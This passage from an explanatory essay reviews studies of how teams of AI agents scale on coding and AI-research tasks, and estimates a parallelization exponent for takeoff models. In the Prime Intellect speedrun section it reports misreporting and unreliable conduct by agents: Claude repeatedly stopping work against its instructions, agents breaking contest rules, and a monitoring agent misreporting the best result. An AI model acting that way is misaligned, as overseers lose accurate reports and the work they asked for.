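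Most notes on the board are at most 100 characters long, and agents open a longer explanation only if they need it. This limits the time agents spend coordinating with one another instead of working on the task.

With one agent, the new programs passed an average of 19.31 percent of the tests. The average rose to 20.68 percent with 8 agents, 26.52 percent with 32 and 28.78 percent with 128. On pandoc alone, the pass rate was 33.89 percent with one agent, 50.94 percent with 128 and 55.06 percent with 1,024. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of times the team doubled in size.

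| Programs | Team size | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 to 8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| All five | 8 to 32 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| All five | 32 to 128 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| pandoc | 1 to 128 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Larger teams did better at every step, but the gains on pandoc were unusually large. The average of the other four programs rose from 15.7 percent with one agent to 23.2 percent with 128, or 1.1 points per doubling. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, so nobody knows whether a team that large would help with the others. They also don't report repeated runs, and chance may explain some of the unevenness in the table.

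The researchers describe new forms of cooperation as the teams grew. Agents in the 8-agent team agreed on how their modules would connect. With 128 agents, some began to choose reviewers based on earlier experience, and with 1,024, several specialized in merging other agents' code. These roles resemble those in Project Sid, and the descriptions also come from researchers reading the agents' logs. Unlike in Project Sid, the team's output is known. But no team of the same size worked without specialists, so it is unclear whether the specialists caused any of the gain.

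### Turning the speed-up into λ

The pass rate is a poor measure of output for estimating λ, because it can't exceed 100 percent and a team that has passed the easy tests has only harder ones left. Using it on pandoc, where the largest team scored 1.6 times as high as the single agent, would give an exponent of only 0.07 on team size.

It is better to compare how long two teams need to reach the same score, because both then have to get through roughly the same easy and hard work. If a team K times as large is S times as fast, then

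λ = ln S / ln K

The 8-agent team first exceeded 30 percent on pandoc at the 90-minute checkpoint, and the 128-agent team did so at the 30-minute checkpoint. Taken at face value, a team with 16 times as many agents was three times as fast, so λ is ln 3 / ln 16, or about 0.4.

This figure is imprecise because the checkpoints were half an hour apart. The small team passed 30 percent between minutes 60 and 90, and the large team passed it within the first 30 minutes. The speed-up was therefore at least 2, and λ at least 0.25. We can't set an upper limit on either, because the large team may have passed 30 percent well before its first checkpoint.

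The staggered launch matters even more. To keep agents from competing for the same work, Zhan and colleagues started only one every 30 seconds during the first hour. After half an hour, about 60 of the 128 agents were running, and the average over that half-hour was about 30. The small team had all 8 agents running within four minutes. The comparison is therefore between roughly 30 agents and 8, a ratio of 3.9 instead of 16. With that ratio, a threefold speed-up gives a λ of ln 3 / ln 3.9, or about 0.8, and the lower bound rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

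Even this depends on a single run per team size. The teams of 32 and 128 launched agents at the same rate, so they had the same number for the first 16 minutes. Yet the larger team was above 30 percent at half an hour, while the smaller one first exceeded it at the next checkpoint. With slightly different luck, both might have passed 30 percent at the same checkpoint.

If the pandoc result carried over to AI research, it would be evidence against 0.4, the forecasters' lowest value for the loss from parallel work, but we could not use it to choose between 0.6 and 0.7.

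### Why this is not the λ of a takeoff model

Rebuilding pandoc is much easier to divide among agents than research. The finished program exists, so an agent can check any guess about correct behaviour by running it. The work also splits into many small pieces, such as converting footnotes or tables, and agents can do most of them in any order. Researchers have no finished version of next year's AI model to compare their work with, and they often can't choose the next experiment until they know the result of the last one.

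The task also required no new ideas, because people had already written all five programs and published the source code. GPT-5.6 Sol had probably seen much of that code in training. A large team that can quickly recall and reassemble known solutions may not be as quick at finding new ones.

Computing power also grew with the team. Each new agent added its own model output, and Zhan and colleagues spread the 1,024 agents over 16 machines. Allowing for the staggered start, the largest team worked about 4,800 agent-hours, roughly 800 times as many as the single agent. In a takeoff, by contrast, extra agents would have to share a limited stock of processors for their experiments, so the pandoc figure is comparable to Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 rather than their 0.3.

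A six-hour programming task also has little serial depth, and nothing in it resembles a three-month training run.

Finally, no human teams attempted the same task, so there is no human λ to compare with the agents' λ, and the returns ratio r depends on that comparison. An agent λ of 0.8 would favor acceleration if human programmers reached 0.6 on pandoc, but would count against it if they reached 0.9.

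### Ten small teams or one big one?

A developer can put many agents in one large team, run them independently and keep the best result, or divide them into small teams and keep the best team's result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these three approaches on 12 automatically scored tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors, completing formal proofs and locating a source of groundwater pollution. The agents worked for 12 hours on each task, except for one cybersecurity task that lasted six.

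Most of the experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they shared a forum where they could post what they had tried and how it had scored. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by an average of 27 percent across all 12. Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100 on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8 to 30 percent.

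Their explanation is statistical. Suppose that the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma), the usual measure of spread. The expected best of N independent attempts is then approximately

expected best = μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

An attempt can come from one agent or a team. A higher mean raises the result by the same amount however many attempts there are, while a wider spread helps only if there are several to choose from, and its benefit grows slowly with their number. The square-root formula overestimates this benefit for the numbers of attempts considered here. The exact multiple of σ is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200.

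For example, in one task the agents had to write a program that classifies the points of a network, and the score ran from 0 to 100.

| | 100 independent agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of one attempt | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Standard deviation | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Number of attempts | 100 | 10 |
| Predicted best | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 |
| Measured best | 81.5 | 95.1 |

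The independent agents make more attempts, but working in teams raises the mean score by more than the extra attempts raise the expected best score. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it does better on average only if its mean score is higher than the expected best score among ten small teams.

The formula works less well when scores don't follow a bell curve, for instance because many attempts fail completely. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it correctly predicted whether the small teams would beat the independent agents.

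Mean scores fell between teams of 64 and teams of 100 on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents copied one another's solutions until the whole team was pursuing one idea. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. But each of these large team sizes was run only once or twice per task. A better forum might also have prevented the fall, because the existing one showed members of large teams only the newest 100 titles and any they had not read, while smaller teams saw the full list. The best team size varied by task. On the network task, two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100.

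In Agensh, by contrast, a team of 1,024 agents still did better than a team of 128. The tasks may account for much of this difference. When agents rebuild pandoc, one agent's work on tables and another's on footnotes both count towards the final score. In most of Wang and colleagues' tasks, only the best solution counts. AI research contains both kinds of work. Many improvements to a training procedure can be combined, but a developer that needs one design for its next model gains little from finding several equally good ones.

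When only the best attempt counts, λ is not constant for independent agents. Going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the expected best score by 0.24 standard deviations, and each further doubling adds less.

### Agents that get stuck

On the network task, the average agent scored 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two independent agents working for 6 hours each had an average best score of 57.6, and a team of two that shared a forum scored 57.4. Two agents therefore achieved more in 6 hours than one did in 12, so they were more than twice as fast. By the formula used for pandoc, λ would be above 1, as though each agent made the other more productive.

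The two independent agents never communicated, so they can't have helped each other. A lone agent often settles on one approach and stops making progress, and a second agent gives the pair another chance to start well. Measuring speed-up against a single agent can therefore make a group look better than it is. This is a good reason to compare 128 agents on pandoc with 8 rather than with one.

### Can weak agents replace strong ones?

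Wang and colleagues also compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, working separately, with as many ten-agent teams of the small Qwen model as the same money would buy. The Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks.

One of the Qwen teams' wins was on filling gaps in a computer-checked mathematical proof. Eight Qwen teams, or 80 agents, reached an expected best score of 52.0 out of 100, and the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 47.9. A single Qwen agent averaged 3.5 on this task. Many agents working together can make up for a large gap in skill, at least when a program can identify the best answer. Otherwise, someone would have to find the one good result among many poor ones.

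The benefit of working in teams also depends on how hard the task is for the model. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the full budget of 100 agents, teams of ten clearly beat independent agents on two of eight tasks, and the other six were ties or near-ties. On several of these tasks, single agents already did so well that cooperation could add little. Teams might become useful again on harder tasks, so the result doesn't show that better models need teams less.

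### When the budget stays the same

In both of these studies, a larger team could use more computing power. The results look much less favourable when the agents have to share a fixed amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave each team the same total budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

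They organized the teams in four ways: agents worked independently, discussed the task as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also discussed the task with each other. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much better or worse the best and worst teams did relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
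| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at the command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 percent. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study regulatory news, another a company's filings and a third its operations before a coordinator combines the findings.

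The Minecraft task was to craft an item, such as a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. This is quantitative support for Altera's remark that technical progress in Project Sid worked best with less communication. Real research also has chains of dependent steps, but few are this short, and agents can pursue several chains at once.

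The total number of turns a team's agents took grew with team size to the power of about 1.7. Doubling the team therefore more than tripled the turns, which left each agent less of the shared budget to think. This growth in turns per agent lowers λ. But the main experiments had at most four agents per team. In a side test with up to nine, one of two Google models did best in teams of seven, and the other in some cases did best in smaller teams. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar rise and fall in accuracy when up to eight agents discussed exam questions in turn.

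Kim and colleagues concluded that, on a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. This is consistent with the gains with 1,024 agents in Agensh, where each agent had its own budget and could ignore most of what the others were doing. A forecaster has to decide which case a takeoff resembles. If extra agents come from more efficient software, each can have as much thinking time as before, as in Agensh. If a company splits the same amount of thinking among more agents, Kim and colleagues' experiment is the better guide.

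They also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold is uncertain because the statistical term that expresses it is no longer significant once the analysis allows for all the data coming from just six sets of tasks. A single agent that already succeeds on most tasks also leaves a team little room for improvement.

There is no one best way to organize a team. Reporting to a coordinator worked best for financial analysis. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, the teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks compared, because workers waited for instructions and could learn from one another only through the manager.

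### Thirty agents that count as two

Agents can also waste effort by thinking alike, even if they spend no time on coordination. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this loss as an effective team size, the number of independent agents that would contribute as much distinct evidence as the actual team. They named the effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found about a century ago that people pulling together each contribute less as the group grows. Their formula comes from survey statistics, where a hundred members of ten families tell a pollster less than a hundred strangers do:

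effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the agents' answers, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents count as 1.9 independent ones, and thirty thousand count as 2.0. As long as ρ stays constant, the effective team size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

But the correlation may fall as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it as a constant divided by N^d, where a larger d means a faster fall. If d is 0, the team's effective size has a fixed upper limit. If d is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. At d = 0.25, for example, a large team needs 16 times as many agents to double its effective size. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only if d is 1 or more.

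The researchers tested teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on exam questions. The agents first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. Thirty debating agents provided as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems with open answers.

To find out whether debate caused this, Bertalanič and Fortuna had other agents revise after seeing only their own earlier answer. On the arithmetic problems, 30 of these agents counted as nearly 6. Agents that saw answers to other questions did about as well. Debate had therefore removed much of the variety. It also raised the share of correct answers by 16 points, slightly less than the 18-point gain when agents reconsidered only their own work.

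Mixing equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents in a team raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 effective agents on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems. This supports Trammell's view that identical weights make agents think alike, but two or three effective agents out of 30 is still very few.

Larger models agreed even more, and the effective size of their teams fell close to 1. This can happen without anything going wrong, because the measure counts 30 agents as one if they all give the correct answer. On a question with a single right answer, better agents will agree more often. Research directions rarely have one right answer, so agreement on them is more likely to mean that the agents have overlooked something.

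The formula is also for agents that all answer the same question. In Agensh, claims on the shared board steered agents to different parts of the program, so copies of one model did different work. The formula therefore doesn't imply that 1,024 agents can do the work of only two. Its low numbers are more relevant when agents in a research organization judge the same thing. If 30 copies of a model review a result and discuss it, their unanimous approval may be little better evidence than the approval of one.

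### An experiment that could measure λ for research

None of these studies measured how quickly teams of different sizes make discoveries that improve AI. Trammell's proposed experiment would measure this by having ever larger groups of agents work for a fixed period. His example of a suitable research problem is making the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient. A program can score the result, and unlike with pandoc, nobody has already written down all the answers.

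To see how the experiment could tell duplicated work from rising difficulty, suppose that each successive 5 percent saving in computing power takes 1.5 times as long to find as the one before, and that a team of 64 finds each saving four times as fast as a team of 4. Their progress over 20 hours would look like this:

| Saving | Team of 4 finds it after | Team of 64 finds it after |
|---|---|---|
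| First | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Second | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| Third | | 9.5 hours |
| Fourth | | 16.25 hours |

At the end of the period, the large team has four savings and the small team has two. The large team spent most of its time on the third and fourth savings, which the small team never attempted. Comparing only the totals ignores this difference and suggests that 16 times as many agents achieve twice as much, which would put λ at ln 2 / ln 16, or 0.25.

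Comparing the times at which both teams reached the same saving gives the correct λ. The small team took 20 hours to reach the second saving and the large team took 5, a speed-up of 4, so λ is ln 4 / ln 16, or 0.5. Rising difficulty does not affect this estimate because both teams have found the same two savings by then. It can be seen separately in the longer gaps between savings within each team. To separate the two effects, the experimenters have to record progress throughout the period as well as at the end.

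If the speed-up stops growing beyond some team size, that size is the parallelization ceiling for the problem. In an invented example, teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents might take 4 hours, 1 hour and 1 hour to reach the second saving. The last 9,000 agents would add no speed, a result that no constant λ above zero can describe. Trammell also wants to see how the ceiling moves when developers invest in better coordination tools. Repeating the experiment over several generations of AI software would give an estimate of c, the exponent that relates the ceiling to software quality. If software doubled in quality and the largest useful team grew from 1,000 agents to 1,600, c would be 0.68, slightly less than the 0.71 needed for acceleration when r is 1.4 and the ceiling limits progress.

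The result would also depend on how the experimenters divide processors among teams. If every agent gets its own processors for experiments, λ reflects only duplication and coordination. If all teams get the same total, large teams will have to wait for experiments, and λ will be closer to the full exponent in a takeoff model. Running both versions would show how much of the loss comes from duplication and coordination and how much from the shortage of processors. Adding teams of human researchers, even small ones, would allow the comparison between agents and people that r depends on.

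## What changes when agent teams do AI research over days or weeks?

The teams that rebuilt pandoc could check a guess in seconds by running the original program. To find out whether a change to the training procedure helps, an AI researcher has to train a model, which may take days, and may have to wait for processors first. Agent-team experiments that last a few hours and use tasks that can be checked quickly leave out most of this waiting.

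Simulated communities leave out the time spent waiting for experiments, even when they cover many years. A year in Science Utopia, Jin and colleagues' simulation of academic careers, ends once the agents have completed its six phases. The agents never wait for an experiment before writing a paper, so ten simulated years take only as long as the model needs to write the text, and a model that ran twice as fast would halve that time.

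Waiting for experiments also limits how much extra agents help. Suppose a team has 10 processors, and each experiment uses one for six hours. The team can run 40 experiments a day, so 40 agents that each propose one a day keep the processors busy. With 100 agents, the queue grows by 60 experiments a day. After a week, a new proposal waits more than ten days. By then other results may have made it pointless, and the agent that proposed it may no longer have the reasons for it in its prompt. The team therefore needs a lasting record of what it has tried, including what didn't work.

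Several groups have tested agents on small versions of such research. Many use nanochat, a program that trains a small language model. An agent edits the program, which then trains a model for five minutes on one H100, a type of graphics processor (GPU) that AI companies use for large models. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to predict each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published this setup in 2026 as "autoresearch", with a single agent repeating these steps.

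### More agents or more processors?

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team that divides the work between analysts, which study earlier results and propose experiments, and experiment agents, which run them. The agents discuss proposals on a forum, form groups around research directions, and regroup when progress stops. The usual team has three analysts and six experiment agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers also tried other team sizes.

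| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |
| Predicting a drug's effect on the heart (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how a virus protein binds (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |

Scores do not rise steadily with team size, and the largest team is never the best. Each entry is a single run, but the researchers repeated the nine-agent runs, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. On the heart task, three nine-agent runs scored between 0.830 and 0.867, so the 14-agent result may be no worse. On the protein task, they scored between 0.635 and 0.685, far below the two-agent team, so chance probably doesn't explain that decline.

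The table can't give a value for λ because it compares teams by the experiments they ran, not the hours they took. Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to run the agents simultaneously, so they ran them in turn. The table therefore shows whether a larger team chooses better experiments, and on nanochat the larger team did not. The researchers also project that nine agents working simultaneously would finish 3.25 times as fast as two. But these projections match the number of experiments divided by the number of agents, including analysts, so they assume that agents never delay one another. A measurement of λ would have to test that assumption.

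In a separate test, Gao and colleagues kept the team the same and changed only the number of GPUs. An experiment on nanochat took 9.7 minutes on average with one GPU, 6.4 minutes with two (1.52 times as fast) and 4.4 minutes with four (2.18 times as fast). Doubling the GPUs doesn't double the speed because the agents also need time to think and to read and write files, which extra GPUs don't shorten. The three measurements suggest that this fixed part takes about three minutes, so even unlimited GPUs would make the team only three or four times as fast. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the fixed part by letting each GPU start the next experiment as soon as it is free.

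A single agent can also use many processors. In a demonstration of its own software for running jobs on cloud computers, SkyPilot gave one agent 16 GPUs. The agent could then test a grid of combinations at once instead of one idea every five minutes. If a company adds both agents and processors and reports faster research, much of the gain may therefore come from the processors.

### Why progress stalls

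A team may stop improving because it has run out of good ideas, which would be an effect of the idea-difficulty exponent β. Tan, Zhou and colleagues found another cause in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026). They gave one agent, four separate agents and a communicating team of four the same total budget for each task, $20 or $40, and ran each arrangement three times.

Four separate agents beat one agent on three of the four tasks. They scored 21 percent higher on a programming-contest problem and 10 percent higher on a grid puzzle, and their code for a simulated processor needed 14 percent fewer cycles. On nanochat, the fourth task, both arrangements averaged 0.980.

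Much of the gain from using four agents instead of one on the contest problem came from avoiding bad runs. The best of the three single-agent runs scored 961,000, almost exactly the four-agent average, but the single-agent average was 795,000. With four attempts, at least one is likely to go well. The same applies to the agents that got stuck in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Extra agents may still have saved time on nanochat, despite the tie. The four agents shared one budget, so by working simultaneously they could have spent it in about a quarter of the time. Reaching the same score four times as fast would put λ at 1. But Tan and colleagues plot progress against money, not time, so their results can't show whether the four agents were faster.

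In all three arrangements, progress slowed long before the budget ran out. Over the second half of the budget, four separate agents improved their average score on the contest problem by only 1.2 percent. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the agents' growing sessions. A session holds every message so far, including the reasoning behind failed attempts, and the model reads all of it before each new proposal. As the sessions grew, the agents became more cautious. On the contest problem, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and its reasoning from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

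On the processor task, single agents often gave up. They made no proposal in 532 of 763 turns, and those turns used two thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agents said they had reached a limit. One agent stopped at 1,710 cycles, which it called the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues took stalled runs on the contest problem and continued each in two ways. Some agents kept their sessions and files, while others started over with only the best program so far. Every agent then made 30 more proposals.

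| Arrangement | Gain with memory kept | Cost | Gain after forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Communicating team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Both groups started from the same program and had the same ideas left to try, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain the difference. Forgetting also cost less because the model had less text to read. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs and the team's gains varied widely.

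Teams whose memory was reset three times during a run had the best average on all four tasks, including nanochat, where they reached 0.961. The gains generally shrank with each reset, though not on every task. On the contest problem, they were 11.2 percent after the first reset, 4.8 percent after the second and 1.7 percent after the third, as one would expect if good ideas were running out by then.

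An experimenter measuring λ and β who saw only the flattening curve could mistake a fault in the agents' memory for a shortage of ideas. Larger teams would not remove the fault, since each agent has its own growing session, but changing a few lines of the harness might.

### What should a team remember?

Forgetting everything also wastes effort. When Gao and colleagues cut all contact between six nanochat agents, five of them discovered the same first improvement, halving the amount of text the model processes per training step. They estimate that the agents used about a third of their budget on such duplicates. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full system.

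AutoScientists avoids this with a shared list of dead ends. Each entry records what an agent tried, how the score changed and why the team rejected the idea. To return to a rejected range, an analyst has to explain what is different this time.

The two findings are compatible. The AutoScientists harness starts a fresh session each time it gives an agent a task, such as proposing two experiments. The agent then reads what it needs from the shared files, which include the list of dead ends. Tan and colleagues always discarded the session and the files together, so their experiment can't show whether agents would do better with a fresh session and a short list of past failures.

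The list of dead ends is not enough by itself. Gao and colleagues gave a single autoresearch agent this list and their team's best nanochat program, which scored 0.9777. None of the agent's next 100 experiments improved the score. Starting from the same point, the team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, although one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting score.

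The team's advantage is less clear when the agents start from the original program. The team reached a score of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, compared with 65 for the single agent, which Gao and colleagues call a 1.9-fold speed-up. However, three team runs ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, and the last of these is slightly worse than the 0.9790 that the single agent had reached after 50 experiments. The team also used more tokens.

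### Sharing helps more when agents look in different places

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organizing four agents that write fast programs for GPUs. The agents worked independently in the first, shared what they had learned in the second, and also had specialized roles in the third. Each agent with a specialized role worked on the whole task, but with its own research approach, background knowledge and set of procedures.

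Compared with independent agents, agents that only shared produced faster programs in five of seven comparisons and slower ones in the other two, by 13 and 31 percent. Agents that shared and also had roles produced the fastest program in all seven, with running times 1.9 to 27.5 percent shorter than those of the independent agents' programs. In one comparison, the running time was 0.523 milliseconds with independent agents, 0.593 with sharing alone, and 0.392 with sharing and roles.

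A likely reason is that sharing draws agents towards the same idea, while different roles keep some of them looking elsewhere. AReaL-RSI also limits what agents share. A leader agent can pass an unsolved problem to only one other agent, to avoid distracting the rest, but can send a supported finding to everyone who may need it. The experiment can't separate the effects of different roles from those of limited sharing. It also had no team with roles but without sharing, so the roles alone might account for the improvement.

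On four AI research tasks, the complete system beat a single Codex agent (OpenAI's coding agent) with both models tested. One task was to choose training data for a small language model, which was then scored on perplexity, a measure of its prediction error. With agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, perplexity was 572 for the single agent and 423 for the complete system. With the stronger GPT-6 Astra, it was 377 and 341, so a single Astra agent did better on this task than a team of Luna agents.

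Each agent in the team had two hours, the same as the single agent, so the team used several times as much computing power. Zhou and colleagues say they have not measured efficiency at equal cost or how the gains change with team size. They also report no repeated runs.

### Two weeks on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants publish their code, and each new record builds on the last. According to METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. At least one idea from the contest, an optimizer called Muon, is now part of much larger models. (An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights.)

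Four of the records list an AI agent as co-contributor. METR judged these contributions to be shallow or moderate in originality, though not clearly different from recent human ones. One agent discovered that a setting in the program had had no effect for months. The public record omits failed attempts and how much the humans guided the agents, so it can't show how productive the agents were.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) documents one attempt much more fully. The company let two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on the contest's optimizer track. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins, regardless of how long they take. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours, equivalent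 to about 42 GPUs running continuously. They lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

The agents depended heavily on people for ideas. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new instead of a combination of published methods, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the other phases, they combined and tuned methods that human contestants had published, often only days before. One of these methods, Contra-Muon, became part of the record-setting program. Claude found Contra-Muon only because the staff restarted Claude after it stopped working, and it then checked the contest's latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

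People also stepped in about 100 times. Many were only checking on progress, but others corrected the agents when they broke the rules or spent too long on one method. Claude repeatedly declared the work finished and waited for direction, although its written instructions told it to continue. This wasted about 22 hours in the first phase. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

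Written notes helped the agents recover after the harness compressed sessions that had grown too long. But Codex read and updated its notes constantly, and Prime Intellect thinks this kept it exploring the same narrow area, much as long sessions did in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

The agents' reports on their own work were not reliable either. Late in the project, a monitoring agent reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, when the logs already contained a better one at 2,949. Prime Intellect found the mistake because the number of steps is recorded for every run.

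Prime Intellect didn't compare different numbers of agents, so the project gives no value for λ. The company describes its experiments as informal and regards them as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

### The expenditure horizon

How impressive a 2 percent improvement is depends on what people would have achieved for the same money. In July 2026, METR proposed making this comparison with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human improve a program by the same amount. Agents are the better value below that budget and humans above it, because agents tend to find some quick improvements and then slow down.

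METR estimated how much human work speedrun improvements take, using interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. On the main track, a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six models starting from the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. With that budget, it gained about 1.3 percent, matching the gain expected of a human contestant at a rate of 1 percent per $2,500. With $10,000, a human would be expected to gain 4 percent, but Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero.

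These figures are preliminary and depend strongly on the human cost. If people need $1,000 for a 1 percent improvement, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks to $120. If they need $10,000, it grows to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort. For example, the estimate leaves out one contestant's background thinking and discussions, which he put at about 500 hours over the year.

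The two older models seemed to make progress during their runs, but it disappeared when METR retested their programs. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance. To stop such flukes from spreading through a team, AutoScientists repeats any experiment whose gain is small enough to be due to chance and accepts the change only if both runs show an improvement.

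Agents also used far more computing power than people. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records combined, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but they could rule many of these out cheaply. GPT-5.5, by contrast, produced about 650 variants, largely different values of the same few settings. METR caused some of the waste by giving every agent constant access to 32 GPUs, so the agents had little reason to economize.

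The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and thought about 70 percent of the ideas were good enough to adopt. He especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own logs. But he described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs", which is of little use for other models.

METR's data can also be used to estimate β. The cost of a 1 percent improvement stayed about the same as contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means β was close to zero and ideas did not get harder to find. But the result rests on rough estimates of human effort, and METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

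### When the agents choose the wrong experiments

In early 2026, Karpathy also tried out a small research organization on nanochat, with four agents running on Claude and four on Codex. He tested several arrangements, including independent researchers and a chief scientist with junior staff. The agents' task was to remove one component of the model, the "logit softcap", without making the model worse. Karpathy's description was not a formal study, and the details here come from a blog post that quotes it, Glen Rhodes' *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*.

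Every agent had its own GPU and its own copy of the code, so the agents did not have to wait for processors or interfere with each other's work, but the results were still poor. Karpathy found the agents "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea", but bad at coming up with ideas and designing experiments. They skipped strong baselines and did not control for running time or computing power. One agent reported that a larger network made better predictions. Karpathy had to explain that this was not a discovery, because a larger network almost always predicts better if it is also allowed to train for longer.

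Prime Intellect's agents made similar mistakes. When they tested a new optimizer, they did not always adjust the learning rate to suit it, so they may have rejected good methods. They also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had Claude thoroughly test removing components, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of the final margin over the human record.

Karpathy predicts that every leading AI laboratory will have swarms of agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His own system worked on only 630 lines of code. He acknowledges that a real laboratory's code is far more complex, but he considers the remaining work "just engineering".

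Whether a swarm would help depends on how varied its ideas are. METR asks why, if an agent beats a human for $1,000, nobody simply runs it twice and gets twice the gain. It answers by comparing research to picking apples, with the agent able to reach only the low branches. Once an agent has found the kinds of improvement it can find, a second copy of the same model has little left to add, while a human can still find others. More copies would find the same kinds of improvement sooner, but not new kinds. In an experiment like Trammell's, this would look like a parallelization ceiling, even if the agents never duplicated an experiment or waited for a GPU. A better model could raise that ceiling without any change in how the team works together.

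## What do the laboratories' own agent workforces show?

Anthropic and OpenAI already use far more agents to develop their models than Karpathy or METR used in their experiments. Unlike simulated societies, these workforces have a goal outside the conversation, use the developers' strongest models, work for months, and produce results that later training runs depend on. But nobody set this work up as an experiment. People direct the agents, the companies do most of the measuring themselves, and neither company has a control group doing the same work without agents.

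### A quarter of the work without twice the progress

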